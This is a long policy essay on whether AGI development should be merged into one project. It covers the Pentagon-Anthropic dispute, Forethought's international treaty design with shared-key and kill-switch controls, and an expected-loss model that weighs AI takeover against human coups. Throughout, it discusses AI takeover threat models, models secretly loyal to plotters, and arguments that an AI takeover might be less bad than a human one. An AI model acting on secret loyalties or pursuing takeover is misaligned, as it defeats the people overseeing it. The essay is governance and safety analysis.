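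Being separate did help Anthropic make the dispute public and survive it. The company had other customers, though it said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. In a merged project they would all have worked for the same organisation, and the argument might have stayed inside it. But losses that large may not encourage other companies to resist. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

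The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Aschenbrenner wanted a government project for much the same reason.

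The case also shows a difficulty with using terms of service as a safeguard. Davidson and colleagues have most confidence in terms that a company can enforce technically. Anthropic's terms were only contractual, and it couldn't see how the military used Claude or shut the model down, so the Pentagon could probably have broken its promise without being caught. A model that refused forbidden orders would be a much stronger check, but it would also be closer to what the appeals court's majority feared. If that ruling stands, suppliers that build in such refusals may be more likely to lose their contracts than to prevent a coup.

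A law passed by Congress would avoid part of this problem. The Pentagon was demanding permission for every lawful use, so a statute against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would have bound it whichever company it bought from. The statute would have bound a single project too. The president could still ignore the law, but would need people or AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

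### Bengio's coalition of laboratories

All of these safeguards depend on institutions in one country. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes a coordinated network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, under shared international governance, to study how to defend people against dangerous AI. With several laboratories, a mistake or abuse of power at one of them need not be catastrophic.

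Governments in the coalition would agree on safety rules together, while each laboratory kept its own staff and models. This answers the main objection better than a single project can, because competing laboratories would still exist. An American president could abandon the rules at home but couldn't close a laboratory in Canada or France. Researchers there could examine an American model with some understanding of how it worked, and the American government wouldn't pay their salaries.

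Allied laboratories could act as a check only if they were close to the frontier, and in 2026 the leading Western developers were effectively all American. A laboratory two years behind would make a poor auditor. America would have to share its models or chips, or its allies would have to spend enormous sums to catch up. Coordination could also weaken the check, because if the laboratories shared every advance, a flaw or secret loyalty in one model might spread to them all. But they might race each other if they shared little.

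### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) sets out a more detailed plan for international control. It is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that several governments set up to build the first global network of communications satellites. America led Intelsat but shared the ownership. According to the series, giving other countries real influence over a few decisions could bring most of the benefits of an international project, while America ran it day to day.

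The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and contract the work out to one or more companies. Other countries, including China, could join later. Those that stayed out but behaved well would get some of the profits, access to released models and promises to respect their sovereignty. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* divides the ownership like this:

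| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members, together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other members and companies that invest | 23% |

Members would vote in proportion to their ownership, so America could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and changing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Members would also vote on the constraints on the AI's values, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person.

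The allies' real veto comes from the rule about founding members. Six of the nine would have to agree to a major decision, so any four could block it. If only votes counted, members opposing America would need more than a third of the total, or about 70% of the votes America didn't hold. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

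Without that rule, the allies might have no veto. Companies could buy some of the last 23%, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, or if nobody had bought any yet, America would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could even amend the treaty by itself. This is probably an oversight in a document that Forethought describes as work in progress, but it shows how much protection can depend on one line of a charter.

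The author expects a coalition to be less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian, for two reasons. Each country would demand checks because it feared the others, and a would-be dictator would have to win over leaders who mostly didn't share that ambition. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting authoritarian rule, the chance that at least five did would be less than one in a thousand. But this applies only where the allies' votes matter. One American leader would decide ordinary questions, so the chance there would still be 10%.

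Much would therefore depend on which decisions counted as ordinary. The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, but it isn't clear whether deployment includes use inside the project. An American-run project might be able to use its best model for AI research for months before its allies could vote on anything. In the coup scenarios, this is the period when a small group gets far ahead.

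### Whether allies could enforce their veto

Besides votes, Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founding member part of the key. Mathematical methods can split a key so that nobody can recover it until a chosen number of members combine their parts. If the number were six, the United States couldn't unlock a stored model without five other members.

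These answer the main objection better than a promise to hold a vote, because a government that broke the agreement could lose the use of the technology. They are still incomplete, because a model has to be unlocked to run, and soldiers could seize an American data centre while the model was running there and try to disable the switch. The author also doubts that America would accept switches on its soil that foreign leaders could use. The suggested alternative is for each founding member to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The allies could then shrink the project, but America could carry on with its own chips.

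Allies would have some power outside the project as well. The Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea could withhold other parts of the supply chain. The author thinks America might join partly to secure these supplies, and partly to share costs and recruit researchers who wouldn't want to help one country dominate the world. This pressure would be greatest while the project was still being built. Once America had enough chips to run a superhuman workforce, it might outlast an embargo or find substitutes for what its allies refused to sell.

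The plan might also keep some developers outside the project. Its summary calls for a ban on outside frontier training, but the draft treaty would let members train models above a set amount of computing power if the project approved and could verify that the models couldn't automate much AI research. Another note in the series argues for limiting only the most dangerous abilities and encouraging useful ones, such as forecasting. Outside developers would then keep some of the skills needed to judge the project's work, but they would need the project's permission and would lack the kind of AI most useful for finding a secret loyalty.

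The author tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. The main doubts are that it would be unfamiliar, might make worse decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The author also now thinks that AI may improve itself less explosively than expected, and that ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for any single project.

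The treaty would also be temporary. Another paper in the series warns that the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, and recommends interim rules so that its founders don't settle everyone's future in advance. Under the draft treaty, members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But after five years with AGI, America might no longer need anything its allies could threaten to withhold.

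## How the risks trade off, and how far power would concentrate anyway

A merger might make AI takeover less likely, because Western developers would stop racing one another. It might also make a human seizure of power more likely, because nobody outside the project could check its leaders. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much each risk changes and which outcome is worse. Davidson and Hadshar doubt the trade is worthwhile, but say they haven't modelled it. Even a very simple model helps separate disagreements about probabilities from disagreements about how bad a dictator would be.

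### A way to compare the two dangers

Let t be the chance of AI takeover, and c the chance that a person or small group seizes power if AI takeover doesn't happen. Let r be how bad such a seizure would be compared with an AI takeover, so that 0.5 means half as bad and 2 means twice as bad. If an AI takeover counts as a loss of 1, and a future with neither disaster as a loss of 0, the expected loss is

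t + (1 − t)cr.

The following numbers are only illustrative. With several projects, t is 20% and c is 5%, so people seize power in 5% of the remaining 80% of cases, or 4% overall. With one project, t is 15% and c is 12%, so the overall chance of a seizure is 10.2%. Merging therefore removes 5 percentage points of takeover risk and adds 6.2 points of seizure risk, so it is worth doing only if r is below about 0.8 (5 ÷ 6.2).

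| How bad a seizure is (r) | Expected loss, several projects | Expected loss, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.201 |
| 0.8 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.354 |

Small changes to the probabilities shift the break-even value of r a lot. Each row below changes only one number in the example.

| Change to the example | Merging is better if r is below |
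|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| One project cuts t to 10% instead of 15% | 1.47 |
| One project cuts t only to 18% | 0.34 |
| c is 8% with one project instead of 12% | 1.79 |
| c is 20% with one project | 0.38 |
| c is already 10% with several projects | 2.27 |
| One project raises t to 21% | Merging is never better |

The last row corresponds to Hadshar's reply to the commenter who thought everything depended on her and Davidson's low estimate of takeover risk. If a merger made China race harder, it could raise t as well as c, and would then do harm whatever r is.

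But if she is wrong about China, the commenter has a good point. Suppose merging removes a quarter of the AI takeover risk, and c is still 5% with several projects and 12% with one. Someone who puts takeover risk at 8% before a merger, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range, should want to merge only if r is below 0.3. Someone who puts it at 40% should want to merge unless a human seizure of power would be nearly twice as bad as an AI takeover. These two people could agree about every effect of merging and still disagree about whether to merge.

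A merger also need not raise c. Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that the companies faced few constraints, and that a single project carefully designed to prevent coups could probably make one less likely than under the existing arrangement. If c were 4% with one project, the merger in the example would be better at any value of r. But Davidson thought that several well-regulated projects would be safer still. The estimates have to assume equally good regulation in both cases, or the comparison will mostly measure the difference between good and bad regulation.

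The formula leaves out some risks that a merger could change, such as war with China or terrorists stealing the weights. The two dangers also overlap more than the formula implies. If someone seizes power with AI and then loses control of the AI, that counts toward t, so a merger that tempted more people to seize power could also raise the risk of AI takeover.

### Estimates of the probabilities

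Almost nobody has put a number on the risk of an AI-enabled coup. Davidson told AXRP that he put it at 10% for the United States, a figure he called "very made up", and that his estimate for AI takeover was about the same. He reasoned that a coup would need a couple of uncertain steps, such as a company leader deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. Two steps with a 40% chance each would give 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or a president might try.

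If an AI takeover and a seizure of power each have a 10% chance overall, c is about 11%, because a seizure can happen only in the 90% of cases without a takeover. A merger that removed a quarter of the takeover risk would lower t from 10% to 7.5%. If the two disasters were equally bad, the merger would be worthwhile only if the overall chance of a seizure stayed below 12.5%.

People who work on the most extreme risks often give higher figures than Davidson's. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in that field gave a median estimate of 25%, and an average of 34%, for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most of these people had chosen the work because the danger worried them, and the question wasn't limited to AI takeover, so 25% is probably too high to use directly as their estimate of t. Forty-three of the 59 also wanted their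 field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median chance of 62% that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters, people with very good records of prediction. A single bad cyberattack could meet that threshold, so these figures can't be used to estimate the chance of AI takeover. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts, a leading concern was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. That would make a seizure of power easier, but companies could also gain such power without one.

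None of these estimates separates the risk with one project from the risk with several. The comparison depends more on how those risks differ than on the overall level of risk, so its most important inputs are still guesses.

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, but thinks extra effort on coups would do more good because fewer people work on them. This is a reason to fund research on preventing coups, but it doesn't make c larger, and someone could accept it while supporting a merger.

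### Would a dictator be worse than an AI takeover?

The commenter who preferred almost any human group to an uncontrolled AI was in effect choosing a low r. Hadshar replied that it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Both could be right, because r is an average over many possible rulers.

Suppose that 95% of the people who might seize power would be 0.3 times as bad as an AI takeover, and that the other 5% would be so cruel that they would be ten times as bad. The average is 0.285 + 0.5 = 0.785, so merging is still slightly better in the original example. If 6% were that cruel, the average would be 0.88 and merging would be worse. The decision would depend on a difference of one percentage point in the share of people who are that cruel, which nobody could measure.

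Davidson makes a longer case for a high r in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay he first published in January 2025. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and ordinary life often does too. AI developers, by contrast, put a lot of effort into rewarding honesty and kindness in their models, and can watch them much more closely than society can watch people. Davidson thought the models of the time were already nicer than most humans, and expected this to remain true on average.

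But an AI that takes over the world is unusual, because its developers' training must have failed somewhere, and its values may be far from what they intended. People's values probably vary less than those of possible future AI systems, so the typical AI that takes over could be worse than the typical human who does.

For example, suppose values are scored from 0 to 100, with future AI systems averaging 70 (standard deviation 30) and people averaging 50 (standard deviation 15). If the scores follow a bell curve and only those scoring below 20 would seize power, the AI systems that seize power average about 8 and the people who do average about 14. So the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the people who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

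Davidson accepts that this selection effect is a reason to worry more about AI. He doesn't think it is decisive, because seizing power depends more on refusing to accept limits than on having terrible long-term goals. Developers might fail to make an AI obey people but succeed in making it care about them. Selection also affects humans, since the people most willing to take over are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and lacking in empathy. Davidson thinks sadism and revenge are more typical of humans than of AIs. He also expects a superhuman AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though he allows that a human ruler could avoid them by taking AI advice. Overall, he leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

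The weakest part of the argument is the inference from current models to future ones. Davidson himself notes that developers may do much more of their later training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward speed and success. An AI shaped mainly by those rewards might fill the future with efficient activity that people would find almost worthless. He still expects such an AI to have some of the kindness developers trained into it and to produce a lot that people would value.

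Readers of the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about what it showed. One concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that the essay's own arguments made human takeover better in expectation than AI takeover. Another thought the essay was right if alignment turned out to be easy but wrong if it was hard, because hard alignment makes an AI takeover worse as well as more likely.

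People who think alignment is hard will therefore tend to have both a higher t and a lower r, each of which favours a merger. People who think it is easy will tend to have the reverse. So the two groups will disagree about merging much more than their estimates of takeover risk alone would suggest.

A different reader pointed out that alignment work matters in cases where developers would otherwise narrowly fail, and that an AI they had almost aligned would probably keep some human values. The takeovers that alignment work prevents are therefore probably milder than average. The same reasoning applies to a merger. If merging prevents only narrow failures, it prevents the milder takeovers, and r should be higher than a comparison with the worst AI takeovers would suggest.

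The strongest disagreement in that discussion was about extinction. One reader argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, and that most of what people want beyond physical comfort, whether love or fear, comes from other people. A dictator would therefore keep subjects, and as long as they were alive, the regime might one day change. Someone else replied that past conquerors needed other people's help, but a ruler who could replace anybody with a funnier, braver and more obedient AI companion might not bother to keep humans around.

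A human ruler might also turn out better than past dictators did. Many of the worst acts of past dictators came from fear of losing power, greed for other people's land or labour, or ignorance of what their policies were doing. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need of anyone's labour, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. Over decades of security and good advice, such a person might become kinder. Cotton-Barratt's account of corruption predicts the opposite, since most people stay decent partly because others can punish them. The ruler might also never ask for the advice that would make them kinder, and nobody could force them to. No one has ever held power that secure, so history is poor evidence for either prediction.

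The reach of the ruler's power also matters. A dictator who controlled one country for ten years would do far less harm than one who controlled the world for ever, so the two cases need different values of r. Davidson told AXRP that a democratic United States would probably not dominate everyone else even if it led in AI, partly because many powerful Americans value trade and feel friendly towards other countries. A dictator free of those influences might try to conquer the rest of the world or charge it extortionate prices for AI. A coup in the leading country, where a merger would take place, would therefore be much worse than a coup elsewhere.

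### Two, three or six projects

Most of the debate compares one project with several, but a small number in between is also worth considering. By mid-2025 Davidson thought that two projects were probably better than one and probably also better than six. This makes sense if most of the reduction in coup risk comes from adding a second project, while going from two to six mostly adds racing. The table extends the earlier example on that assumption, again with invented probabilities.

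| Number of projects | Chance of AI takeover (t) | Chance of a seizure otherwise (c) | Best choice if r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 12% | below 0.34 |
| Two | 16.5% | 7% | between 0.34 and 1.6 |
| Three | 18% | 6% | between 1.6 and 2.2 |
| Six | 20% | 5% | above 2.2 |

Two projects are best over a wide range of values, including 0.8, where one project and six were equally good. People who disagree a great deal about dictators could therefore agree on two projects if they accepted the probabilities.

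A second project could help to prevent a coup in ways that one project could not easily copy. Besides checking each other's models for secret loyalties, two companies could share control of an army. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI might control a military robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter, the chance that both were would be only 0.25%. The danger of a coup would be lower still, because both would have to be loyal to the same plotter. The disadvantage is that the army would be easier to sabotage, since either company's AI could disable the robot and the chance that at least one was disloyal would be almost 10%.

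It is much less clear that two projects would be safer than six from AI takeover. Two developers are safer than four or five in Gan's model, but Polborn's model implies that more competitors are safer. If the American projects compete with one serious Chinese developer, and the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the incentive to be reckless in Polborn's formula is 0.25 with one American project, 0.22 with two and 0.12 with six. That would be a reason to keep six American projects. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, while Polborn's treats all competitors as roughly equal, so neither describes the real situation very well.

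If there were only two projects, one or both might also fail. Suppose that each project has an independent 20% chance of dropping out or falling hopelessly behind during the dangerous period. If two projects start, there is a 36% chance that fewer than two remain at the end. With three the chance is 10%, and with six about 0.2%. So there is a good case for a spare project even if two would be enough at any given moment. Two companies could also collude more easily than six, and a president who wanted something improper would have fewer people to win over.

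Hadshar's guess that the government could provide very strong security for two to five projects fits the same range. Together these arguments give some support to having a few projects, perhaps three, with strict rules to limit racing between them. They give less support to closing projects to reach that number, since companies would race to be among the survivors, and whoever chose the survivors would have a lot of power over them.

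### If one project is coming anyway

Some people think AGI development will end up in one project whatever anybody decides, so it would be better to build a good one early than to wait for a bad one. Forethought agrees that this would follow if a single project were inevitable, but it considers a single project plausible, not inevitable.

Even a moderate chance of ending up with one project anyway would matter. In the original example, suppose that without a deliberate merger there is a 20% chance that one project emerges late and badly designed, with t and c both at 20%. Keeping several projects now would then carry an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.064r, and a deliberate merger would be better if r were below 1.3, rather than 0.8. If the chance were 40%, the merger would be better if r were below about 3.6. The case for merging early can therefore hold even if a merger isn't inevitable, but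 only if the deliberate project would be a good deal better than the accidental one. It also assumes that nothing else could make the accidental one less likely.

### Economies of scale

If each new generation of models costs much more to train than the last, fewer companies will be able to pay for it. Forethought agrees that this favours fewer projects but doesn't think it has to leave only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs.

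Suppose training costs each project $100 billion and total revenue is $300 billion. Two projects would get $150 billion each, and three would break even. This assumes that total revenue stays the same when a competitor enters, which is doubtful because competitors with similar products cut their prices, as Oscar pointed out in the discussion of the Forethought note. If a second project halved total revenue to $150 billion, each would get $75 billion and neither would cover its costs. A monopoly's revenue would then have to be well over twice its cost for a second project to be viable, unless the two sold different things.

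Forethought also replies that two projects may both survive even where one would be cheaper, since free markets don't always eliminate duplicated spending. It adds that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost, and that antitrust law creates strong pressure against a monopoly.

The West still had several AI developers in 2026, despite rising costs. The heads of several companies signed the White House accord in September. In June, according to CFR, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the French company Mistral joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit. OpenAI alone was worth about $850 billion by then, so investors were evidently willing to fund more than one very expensive project.

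This is good evidence against the claim that costs had already made a single project unavoidable, but weaker evidence about what comes next. A company's value depends on the profits investors expect, which may not arrive. If training became ten times as expensive and revenue grew only threefold, some companies would have to drop out or merge. Two or three might still remain, particularly if the government wanted more than one supplier.

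### Government involvement

Aschenbrenner expects a government project by 2028 at the latest, while Forethought thinks contracts and partnerships could give the government the involvement it wants without a merger.

A commenter on the note took this further, arguing that the government would almost certainly take control of AGI before it transformed the world, using emergency powers or new laws if necessary. It might not need them, since an official could turn up at a company and ask to be kept informed of important decisions. But the commenter didn't expect the government to merge the companies, because bureaucracy would slow them down, which the incoming Trump administration also believed. One of the note's authors agreed that control without nationalisation was more likely, but doubted that Americans would agree in time that AGI was an emergency, and thought different groups might each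 have their own account of what was happening.

Events in 2026 mostly fit the commenter's prediction. The government tried to force Anthropic to change its terms, temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, discussed taking shares in several companies and set up a task force on AI. None of these actions merged any developers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also gave officials a reason to keep several suppliers, since they could punish one company and buy from the others.

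A crisis could change this quickly. If China stole a company's weights, or an AI system caused a disaster, officials who had been content with several suppliers might decide that only one secure site was safe. Aschenbrenner's deadline has also not passed. But so far the government has gained more control over AI without reducing the number of developers, so it is hard to assume that government involvement naturally leads to a merger.

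### A lead that keeps growing

The most worrying route to a single project could happen without anyone choosing it. A company whose AI can do AI research might improve its models so fast that the other companies no longer matter. Even if its competitors reached each stage only six months later, the company could make five ordinary years of progress in that time if research ran at ten times its ordinary speed.

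AI was doing a rapidly growing share of this work in 2026. By August it led 26% of research and development at Anthropic, but that may have had a fairly small effect on overall speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% instantly, research would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as AI took over the last of the work, so a lead that seemed harmless in 2026 could quickly become overwhelming.

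The leading companies seemed fairly close in late 2026, since Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that could find weaknesses in internet cryptography. But one may have been months ahead, and the models a company sells can lag behind those it uses for its own research. The companies may have stayed close partly because people move between them and take ideas along, which Davidson agreed on AXRP helps keep any one company from pulling far ahead. This effect would weaken as AI replaced the researchers, since a company's AI doesn't leave to work for a competitor.

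Forethought would limit a runaway lead through outside oversight, cheap access to models close to the leader's best, and the required sale of older models' weights. Selling the weights would do the most to keep other developers in existence, because they could use the weights to speed up their own research. But if followers could never fall far behind, the leader would stay under pressure and have less time to stop and study a dangerous result. A rule meant to reduce c could therefore increase t, and a merger could do the opposite.

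The rule would also have to be in place before any company pulled far ahead. A company with a small lead might accept it, since it could be the one buying older models the following year. A company with a large and growing lead would have much more to lose and, if the experts CFR surveyed are right to worry, more power over the officials enforcing the rule.
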